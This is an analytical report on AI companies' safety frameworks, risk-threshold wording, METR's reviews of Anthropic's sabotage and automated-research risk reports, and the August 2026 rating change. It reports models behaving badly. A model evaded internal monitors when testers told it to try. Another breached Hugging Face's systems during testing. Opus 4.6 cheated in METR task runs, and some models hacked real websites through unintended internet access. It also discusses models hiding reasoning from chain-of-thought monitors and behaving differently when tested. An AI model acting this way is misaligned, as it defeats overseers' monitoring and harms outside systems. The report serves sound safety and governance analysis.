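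OpenAI presented the revision as a clarification, but may have made it partly because its models were nearing a threshold. Two months later, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, the company was already describing the safeguards it would add, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

### The first "Critical" model

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

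- it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human help,
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI acted on "cannot rule out" before it knew whether Astra met the threshold, pausing any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. It concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the model did meet the threshold. Working with experts, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. It had also found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test built from recent vulnerabilities. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, so OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious reading.

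Two days later OpenAI broadly released the model, which was rated "Critical", but restricted access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Three years earlier, in 2023, OpenAI would have had to stop developing any model still rated Critical after safeguards.

The release depended on the judgement that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI's evidence was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try. Readers have no stated standard for how these results led to the judgement.

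By then, OpenAI had decided to revise the framework again. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gave as reasons Astra's results and an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach happened during testing, before any release decision, and OpenAI wanted a framework that unified its safeguards across training as well as deployment. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that the rewrite was under way on 18 August.

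### Google DeepMind adds a lower level

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added risks to its framework. It lists version 2.0 in February 2025, 3.0 in September 2025 and 3.1 in April 2026. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, version 2.0 added deceptive alignment, the danger that a model hides its real aims. Version 3.0 added harmful manipulation, the danger that someone could misuse a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings.

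In version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) also sharpened the definitions of its critical capability levels to identify the threats that needed the strictest treatment. In April 2026, a year after OpenAI had removed two lower levels, DeepMind added a lower level of its own, called tracked capability levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these require a proportionate assessment when a risk becomes significant but has not yet reached the critical level.

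Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* now lists "inherent risk assessment" as a separate step in its table of contents. In risk management, inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards, so the term makes explicit a distinction that readers of OpenAI's label "High" have to look up. DeepMind said it made its changes because of new and emerging threats. It also updates the framework at least once a year, so some revisions may be due as much to that schedule as to any event.

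### Anthropic replaces fixed tests with arguments

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, stopped using "ASL" for both capabilities and safeguards. The term now referred only to safeguards, and capability thresholds described the abilities that required those safeguards. The IPCC made a similar change in 2005 when it separated likelihood from confidence.

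The same version dropped the fixed tests. Anthropic would instead make an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of revisions that the change came from a year's experience. It had completed one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, so they might have underestimated it.

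The first policy had also set a safety margin of a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods using it. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish that margin. Anthropic admitted that researchers could not yet predict with confidence how large a buffer they needed. The sixfold figure was more precise than the science could support, as was "about 8 in 10" for African harvests.

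Two smaller revisions followed. In March 2025, version 2.1 separated two thresholds for AI research and added one for helping state weapons programmes. In May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, excluding all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that month. It argued that a biological attack was more likely to come from a user who had tricked a model than from an employee who had stolen one. That is plausible, but the change was also convenient, because it made the standard easier to meet just as the company had to meet it.

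By 2026 the thresholds had become hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to resolve this, but the results were ambiguous too. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time a trial ends.

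### The dispute over version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 removed that commitment and divided the safeguards into those the company planned to adopt regardless of what others did and those it recommended to the whole industry. Security against theft by well-resourced attackers, including state-backed ones, became a recommendation.

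Anthropic defended the change mainly by saying it could not carry out the old policy alone. If it paused while less careful companies continued, it argued, those companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The highest level of security described by RAND, a research institute, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. And a model crossing a threshold would not have persuaded other companies or governments to act, because nobody could show clearly that it had crossed one.

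*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, adds a further argument from Anthropic's side. The company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. In a doubtful case, a company's "no" is weaker evidence that it is below the threshold if a "yes" would halt its main business and a "no" would have no such effect.

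The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Under the new policy, the recommended standard is usually a "strong argument" that a danger is under control, and the company decides whether its own argument is strong. Mowshowitz doubted that this standard could ever stop a release, because a company that badly wants to convince itself can always do so. Semafor described the change as Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause.

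Williams and Freund were also critical at first but became more positive after studying the text. They noted that the pledge had never been unconditional. The first version had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", and the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards. They thought dropping the commitment openly was more honest than keeping it and then invoking the exception. But they also thought a pause would have credibly signaled danger, and that a published report calling the risk unacceptable would not cause the same reaction.

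The timing gives the critics some support. The old policy required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold, but conceded that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold from the policy. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, had been pushing for it for about a year, so the February results did not cause it. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although by its own judgement the policy did not require one.

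That report weakens one of Anthropic's own arguments. The company already had a reasonable way to handle ambiguity. When it was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold, it acted as though the model had. This worked for ASL-3 and again for Opus 4.6. It stops working when no company can build the required safeguards, and even perfect tests would not have solved that problem.

### Risk reports without a scale

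Version 3.0 replaced the pledge with the risk reports, due every three to six months. Each report must assess, for every threat model, the risk that remains after safeguards, then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

The policy sets no scale for stating these conclusions. Anthropic described the reports as documents that "quantify risk", but the rules do not require a number or define "low". IPCC authors also had no set scale before 2000.

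The rules for external review are more detailed. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see the report with almost nothing removed. Their published comments must cover the quality of the report's reasoning, any disagreement with its main claims and whether the public redactions were reasonable. But a review is required only when the report covers a model above the threshold for automated research and Anthropic judges that the redactions prevent outsiders from assessing the conclusions. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review.

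### One threshold, five wordings

Anthropic has had most trouble defining the point at which AI speeds up AI research dangerously.

| Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Models that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating the rate of scaling |
| 3.0, February 2026 | One level: a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
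| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, but the doubling must be in overall AI progress and not in researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models that could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or a doubled rate of progress, observed or expected, that is plausibly due to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration |

Outside readers prompted the April change by pointing out that version 3.0 could refer either to doubling the rate of progress or to researchers working twice as fast. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives an example of the difference. Suppose that in a normal year computing power for training triples and the methods become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Researchers who work twice as fast might achieve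 far less, because they would still have to wait for chips.

Under the July change, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI sped up progress while other causes slowed it by the same amount, leaving the overall rate constant. The company reasons that such a balance could continue, whereas the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration. This choice is defensible, but it means that AI could be doing a very large share of the research before the threshold is crossed. It also means that the threshold can now depend on the pace of a whole field, which no test of a single model can measure.

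In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The February threshold covered models that could significantly help expert teams cause damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The May threshold lowers the required harm to a level comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but the model must be more capable, able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A reader told only that a model was "below the threshold" in both months could not tell whether the two statements meant the same thing.

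### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds, which may be tiered, for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not require outside assessment, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A regulator would struggle to prove that a rating of "low" was false if the developer had never defined the term.

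The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that their model has not reached. They send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary if needed to reduce risk. They must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The Code also asks them to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it lets them do so in words that it does not define.

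The thresholds for harm also differ. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's "severe harm" begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, without a figure, and addresses the legal definitions in separate documents.

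### The same words side by side

| Label | Where | What it describes | Are safeguards taken into account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | OpenAI, 2023 | The highest of four risk grades | Graded both before and after |
| Critical | OpenAI, 2025 | An ability that could open a new route to severe harm | No |
| Critical capability level | Google DeepMind | An ability that may raise the risk of severe harm | No |
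| High | OpenAI, 2023 | The second-highest of four risk grades | Graded both before and after |
| High | OpenAI, 2025 | An ability that could widen an existing route to severe harm | No |
| Low | OpenAI, 2023 | The lowest of four risk grades | Graded both before and after |
| Low | Anthropic's risk reports, 2026 | The overall risk that remains | Yes |
| ASL-3 | Anthropic, 2023 | A class of models and the safeguards they need | Included in the label |
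| ASL-3 | Anthropic, since 2024 | A set of safeguards | The label names them |

DeepMind's "critical" is closer to OpenAI's "High" than to OpenAI's "Critical", because only OpenAI's "Critical" requires an entirely new route to harm. A newspaper that reported a "critical" model from each company would be describing two different levels of risk.

Sometimes two developers' risk levels can't be compared because only one developer's framework covers the risk. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating for cybersecurity, and Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had removed cyber operations from its framework six months earlier without explaining why.

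## The first reviews of an AI developer's "very low" rating, October 2025 to May 2026

Anthropic rated the danger of sabotage by its models "very low" three times between October 2025 and April 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the October and February ratings, and then Anthropic's "very low" rating for a different danger, automated research. METR agreed with each rating it reviewed, but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was too weak to establish the one for automated research.

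### Three wordings and no number

In these reports, sabotage means a model misusing its access inside an organisation in a way that makes a later disaster more likely, for example by tampering with safety research.

| Date | Model | Rating | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "Very low, but not completely negligible" | Catastrophic outcomes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" | Catastrophic outcomes |
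| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" | Significantly harmful outcomes |

Some of the differences in wording probably mean nothing. In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) used both "not completely negligible" and "not negligible", and Bowman and colleagues used "not fully negligible" when they announced it. But nobody had defined these phrases, so readers could not be sure whether they differed in meaning.

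None of the reports gives a probability for "very low". In the pilot, Anthropic explained that it did not understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on "a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". That is a good reason not to give a figure such as "0.3%", but a range such as "below 1%" requires much less precision, and readers would then have known that the company did not mean a 5% chance.

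Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 described likelihood through two hypothetical cases. Sabotage would be "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing it. It would be "highly plausible" if models did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Opus 4.6 was somewhere in between. Anthropic used it both with and without human operators, and it was capable but not fully reliable at tasks that take a specialist hours.

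In its February *Risk Report*, Anthropic prioritized sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half, for instance from 2% to 3%. It did not give a figure for how likely such sabotage was.

The April wording comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to a small group of customers. Anthropic considered the model the best-aligned it had released, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what the company intended. The company still judged it riskier than earlier models because it was much more capable and worked more independently.

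Readers can tell from "higher than for previous models" which way the risk had moved, but the comparison is not exact because Anthropic also changed what it was rating. In February the threat included innocent mistakes a model might make in high-stakes situations, while in April Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes". It also dropped two of February's eight routes to harm, sabotage at other AI developers and in governments, because the model was not generally available. Both changes would lower the probability, but replacing "catastrophic" with "significantly harmful" would raise it because more outcomes count.

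Anthropic also split the April assessment into the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that such an attempt succeeds. For example, if the first were 2% and the second 10%, the overall risk would be 0.2%. Anthropic stated its overall rating only in words.

The February *Risk Report* covered three threats besides sabotage. Anthropic rated automated research "very low", known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and new ones "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The rating for new weapons is the most informative of the report's four ratings because it conveys how weak the evidence is as well as how large the risk is.

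Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic used "low" and "very low" almost interchangeably. It summed up all four risks as "low". It called the risk from automated research "low for the time being", then "very low" two pages later. The distinction mattered in August, when Anthropic raised its sabotage rating from "very low" to "low".

### How METR grades a claim

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the organisation divided Anthropic's argument into its main claims and graded each one on three points:

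- adequacy of information, meaning whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps that it could easily have filled,
- analytical rigor, meaning whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic judged the strength of its own evidence correctly,
- agreement with the claim, meaning whether METR believes that strong evidence supports it, in the report or elsewhere.

METR also lists its objections and marks each as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, but METR does not think it affects the key conclusion. A critical issue probably affects the key conclusion.

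The severity of an issue therefore depends on whether METR still accepts the conclusion, for whatever reason. Suppose an engineer certifies a bridge using a faulty calculation, but an inspector knows from a separate load test that the bridge is sound. On METR's scale, the faulty calculation would be significant, but it could be critical if nobody had done the load test.

### The reviews of October 2025 and March 2026

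METR began its formal review of the pilot report on 20 August 2025 and assessed the draft it received on 26 October. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, after Anthropic had revised the report to address many of the objections.

One of METR's questions led Anthropic to find a mistake. Anthropic relied partly on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. If training penalises a model for writing about bad intentions, the model may stop writing about them but still have them. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

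METR's main remaining objection, a related one, concerned Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that some misaligned reasoning, such as recognising that it was being tested, might be simple enough for the model to do without writing it down. The model might then behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. This slightly lowered METR's confidence, but it still thought such behaviour unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

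METR had to take some of Anthropic's information on trust. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It planned to interview employees to check Anthropic's written answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but, like Anthropic, used two terms for the risk of catastrophic sabotage, "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed assessment. Neither organisation had defined these terms, so their agreement does not show that they had the same level of risk in mind.

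METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", though it had two major objections.

The first was that Anthropic's tests of the model's alignment might miss bad behaviour, partly because the model could recognise an artificial test. METR also knew of misbehaviour that those tests had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in five. The comparison is rough because METR used different equipment and methods of detecting cheating for the two models. Still, METR graded itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from such tests.

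The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR recommended a more rigorous way to rule out dangerous abilities.

Anthropic revised the report before METR published. In its second March review, which covered the version dated 3 March, METR removed two significant and six minor issues. It now fully agreed that Anthropic's usual training was relatively unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals, but it kept both major objections and the overall grade. METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

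### The survey behind the rating for automated research

The survey mattered even more to Anthropic's rating for automated research. The threat is that AI takes over most of the work of research in important fields. Progress could then become so fast that it upsets the balance of power between countries, or lets AI systems with dangerous goals cause enormous harm. Anthropic's argument had three steps:

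1. Opus 4.6 is not close to being able to fully automate AI research.
2. AI research serves as an early proxy for other fields, such as weapons development and energy.
3. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

Anthropic's tests no longer provided much support for the first step. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one set of internal research tests. On another set, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. The company also tracked whether its models were improving faster than before. Its best estimate, made with low confidence, was that progress had been fairly steady.

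Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff on whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its first March review, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. While preparing its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

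| | Below 50% | Likely | Already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After the follow-up | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic reported them | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic thought the fifth person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but the missing answer still can't be counted as a "no". METR rated this a significant issue with the information in the report.

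METR had a minor concern about the follow-up itself, which was that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, which gave no sign of strong pressure. Even without pressure, contacting only the people who gave high answers can bias a result. Suppose four employees misread the question, and two answer too high and two too low. Checking only the high answers would correct two mistakes and leave the two that made the model look safer than it was.

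The form may also have encouraged low answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" the threshold. The crucial question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this wording a minor issue too.

A more serious problem was that employees might be unable to judge the matter at all. METR had run randomised trials on how AI affects software developers' productivity, which had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their own work. It especially doubted that staff who had used a model only briefly could predict the most it might achieve with better tools.

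METR also objected to the steps that followed. It thought AI research probably was an early proxy for other fields, but wanted Anthropic to argue for this, ideally by comparing AI's progress in each field. It also objected that AI might speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. If AI systems did the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

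A model that is far from replacing a researcher can still change how much research gets done. In the survey, staff estimated that the model had increased their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, though METR's doubts about self-reports apply to these figures as well.

### Why "below 50%" cannot support "very low"

An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 49% would both have chosen the lowest answer. If all 16 had believed the chance was 40%, which is too high to count as "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, Anthropic would still have recorded the most reassuring result the survey allowed.

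Sixteen answers below 50% do not support a stronger conclusion than "below 50%", because the employees were all estimating the same probability. Their answers can't be combined like separate coin flips, which would come up heads 16 times in a row only about once in 65,000 tries. If 16 forecasters each put the chance of rain at 40%, the chance of rain is still about 40%. A survey of 1,600 employees with the same options would have had the same upper limit, so METR was right to treat the small sample as a minor issue and the missing options as a significant one.

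Anthropic could reply that the survey was about an ability, while "very low" described the risk of a catastrophe. For the route to catastrophe that Anthropic considered, the two are related as follows:

Risk of catastrophe = chance that the model has the ability × chance of catastrophe if it does

If there is a 40% chance that the model has the ability, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does, the overall risk is 2%. If the chance that it has the ability is only 1%, the risk falls to 0.05%. If that chance is known only to be "below 50%", the chance of catastrophe given the ability would have to be under 2% to keep the overall risk below 1%. Anthropic did not argue for a figure that low. It wrote that disasters on this scale were "at least plausible" once AI could automate nearly everything people do in research, and it based its rating on the model's limited abilities.

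Two points make Anthropic's conclusion more believable. Replacing one entry-level researcher is much easier than automating a whole field, so staff who gave the replacement a 40% chance might have given full automation 1%. The survey question also allowed for three months of improvements, so it covered more than the model could do at the time. But Anthropic did not ask staff for the probability of full automation, so nobody can tell from the survey how much lower that probability would have been.

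METR proposed adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It described the 1% option as closer to "very low", and neither organisation came nearer to defining that phrase numerically in these exchanges. METR also asked for more participants, more neutral wording and a description of how long each person had used the model. With these changes, Anthropic could at least have learned whether its staff shared its view, though the staff might still have been wrong.

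### The evidence that persuaded METR

METR also concluded that the risk from automated research was very low, but largely for different reasons from Anthropic's. It relied on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately sent METR more information, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found this useful but still needed the outside evidence.

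Its grades reflect the difference only slightly. The table compares the main conclusion in each review. It uses the 2026 name, "significant issues", for the grade that METR called "non-critical" in 2025.

| Review | Rating under review | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage, Opus 4 | Significant issues | Significant issues | Agree |
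| March 2026 | Sabotage, Opus 4.6 | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| May 2026, updated version | Automated research, Opus 4.6 | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

In October, METR judged the evidence in the report rigorous enough overall to support the conclusion, but in May it judged the evidence inadequate. Yet the grades alone make the May report look better, because of how METR defines a critical issue. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have marked some issues as critical if the answers had not been good enough. It did not use that grade because it already believed the conclusion on other grounds.

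METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research, but was "uncertain" about the intermediate claim that this was sufficient to consider the risk low. It nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low.

Months of uneventful public use are good evidence that a model was not as dangerous as feared, but nobody has this evidence on the day of release. If Anthropic's rating had been wrong, people would have found out through public use. METR's own evaluations avoid this problem when it can run them before release, but those it cited here mainly measured software tasks. METR acknowledged that it lacked the expertise to investigate whether AI research was a good proxy for fields such as biological weapons or cybersecurity. Its agreement that the risk was very low "in any domain" therefore relied heavily on the absence of public reports, and a company or government that had automated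 its research might not announce it.

### Two versions of the May review

METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. One assessed the *Risk Report* as it then stood, and the other allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make in response. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing from either version.

METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections. The first, which resolved a significant issue, was to make clear that one participant had never directly answered the crucial question. The second, which resolved a minor issue, was to add the word "modest" to the description of improvements to the model's tools and supporting software. Without "modest", readers would think staff had ruled out the model replacing a researcher even with major improvements, when they had ruled it out only with modest ones.

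These corrections would make the description of the survey accurate without making the survey stronger. Anthropic would have had to ask its staff again to replace "below 50%" with a lower figure. The updated review therefore kept the objections to the answer options, the reliability of staff judgements and the reasoning from the survey to the rating. METR (2026) published both versions on 8 May and recommended that people read the original, which described the report Anthropic had given it.

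By then Anthropic had already assessed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR had started its review on 6 March, and Anthropic had published the Mythos Preview assessment on 7 April. METR stated that its conclusion applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Mythos Preview was not generally available, so the public had much less experience with it, and the kind of evidence that had reassured METR about Opus 4.6 was harder to obtain.

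## From "very low" to "low", August to December 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, which its earlier reports had called sabotage, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said its arguments still supported "very low". Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company chose the higher rating "in an abundance of caution" because its overall uncertainty had increased.

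The 186-page report covered events up to 15 July. Its misalignment section dealt mainly with Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic used internally and did not plan to release.

### The claims behind the rating

Anthropic counted a process inside a model as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would call it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for the model. The process also had to be able to influence the model's output, though the output could look harmless.

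The company divided misalignment into three kinds. The first is misalignment it already knows about. The second is unknown and pervasive, appearing in so many situations that training or testing should reveal it. The third is unknown and context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic broke down the risk from each kind in the same way:

Risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

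Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden tendency, a 10% chance that the tendency would lead to a catastrophe without safeguards, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.25%. Anthropic stated its own main claims in words rather than numbers, and the table lists them beside Mowshowitz's reactions.

| | Anthropic's claim | Mowshowitz's reaction |
|---|---|---|
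| 1 | Models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities | Probably true for now |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is "low" | Reasonable, if only catastrophes count |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" | Agrees, with doubts about the arguments |
| 4 | Unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment would do "low" expected harm, though Anthropic is less sure of this than of claim 3 | Probably true, but the arguments are weak |
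| 5 | Safeguards are "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Sceptical of several arguments |
| 6 | Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Disagrees |
| 7 | The list of routes to harm is "sufficient" | Disagrees |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low" | Makes "low" the minimum for the total |

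Anthropic supported the "very unlikely" in claim 3 with four weaker judgements. Experience with earlier models and alignment tests of the current models each led it to judge such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and a study of the current models' actual training each led it to judge the misalignment "somewhat unlikely".

Independent pieces of weak evidence can add up to a strong conclusion. If each of four independent lines of evidence would lower a 50% chance to 25% by itself, together they would lower it to about 1%. Lines of evidence that share a weakness would lower it much less. For example, a model that recognises when people are testing it might have passed the tests of earlier versions as well as the current ones. Anthropic argued that such awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests. Mowshowitz thought it undermines them far more in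 the case that matters, where the model is dangerous.

Claim 1 is a weakness of this kind for the whole argument. A model with strong covert capabilities could reason without writing its thoughts down, disguise its actions, or misbehave only when it was unlikely to be caught. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if models had such capabilities. Safeguards that depend on reading a model's reasoning would then fail along with the tests, so the two are not independent protections.

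Anthropic also had recent reason to doubt its monitoring. It attributed the higher rating partly to disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz pointed out that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing and hacked real websites in three of those cases. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Although these incidents were not catastrophes, they weaken the argument that the company would notice the beginnings of one.

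### One word for the risk and the doubt

The change from "very low" to "low" is easy to defend, because doubt about a reassuring argument is a reason to expect more risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% if models lack covert capabilities and 5% if they have them. An assessor who is 98% sure the models lack these capabilities should estimate the overall risk at about 0.2% (0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5%). If the assessor becomes only 80% sure, the estimate rises to about 1.1%, more than five times as high, even though the models have not changed.

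Allowing for doubt mostly raises the estimate because the original was so close to zero. The estimate can fall by only a fraction of a percentage point if the assessor was too pessimistic, but it can rise by several points if the assessor was too optimistic. On this reading, "low" was Anthropic's estimate after allowing for its doubts, and "an abundance of caution" makes the rating sound more cautious than it was.

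Mowshowitz agreed with the rating. He would have chosen "low" even if he accepted all the claims about natural misalignment, because so much could be wrong with the model of risk behind them. Claim 8 also leads to this rating. If the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", the risk from all misalignment must be at least "low", because it includes the engineered kind. Anthropic can only have meant "very low" to describe the risk from natural misalignment.

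The argument against this is that readers can no longer tell from the single word what changed. A rise from "very low" to "low" could mean that models had become more dangerous, that the safeguards had become weaker, or that the company trusted its own tests less. Better safeguards would help with the first two, but the third calls for better tests, which might show that the risk had been very low all along. If the next report returns to "very low", readers will again have to find out whether the models or the evidence improved.

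Axios put "Anthropic sees AI risks rising" in its headline, treating the new word as a measurement of danger, as most people would. The article did mention the cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic handled doubt differently elsewhere in the same report. It rated the risk from automated research "low" and added separately that it was less confident in this assessment than in its earlier ones. In claim 4 it also gave an estimate and a comparison of confidence. The two "low" ratings are therefore not directly comparable, because the one for misalignment includes an allowance for doubt, while the doubt about automated research is reported separately. IPCC authors created the same problem in 2007, when some lowered a likelihood to account for doubts about their models and others reported those doubts as a level of confidence.

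Of the two terms, "low" was the better choice, because keeping "very low" after finding that the monitoring had missed real incidents would have been more misleading. But Anthropic could have written that its central estimate was still very low and that its confidence in that estimate had fallen. It had already used similar wording in claim 4.

### A review of the text alone

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. The report did include a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude. That review included a concern Mowshowitz also raised, that developers who know what they will measure may end up training models to do well on it. The criticism is useful, but the review was not external because Claude is Anthropic's product.

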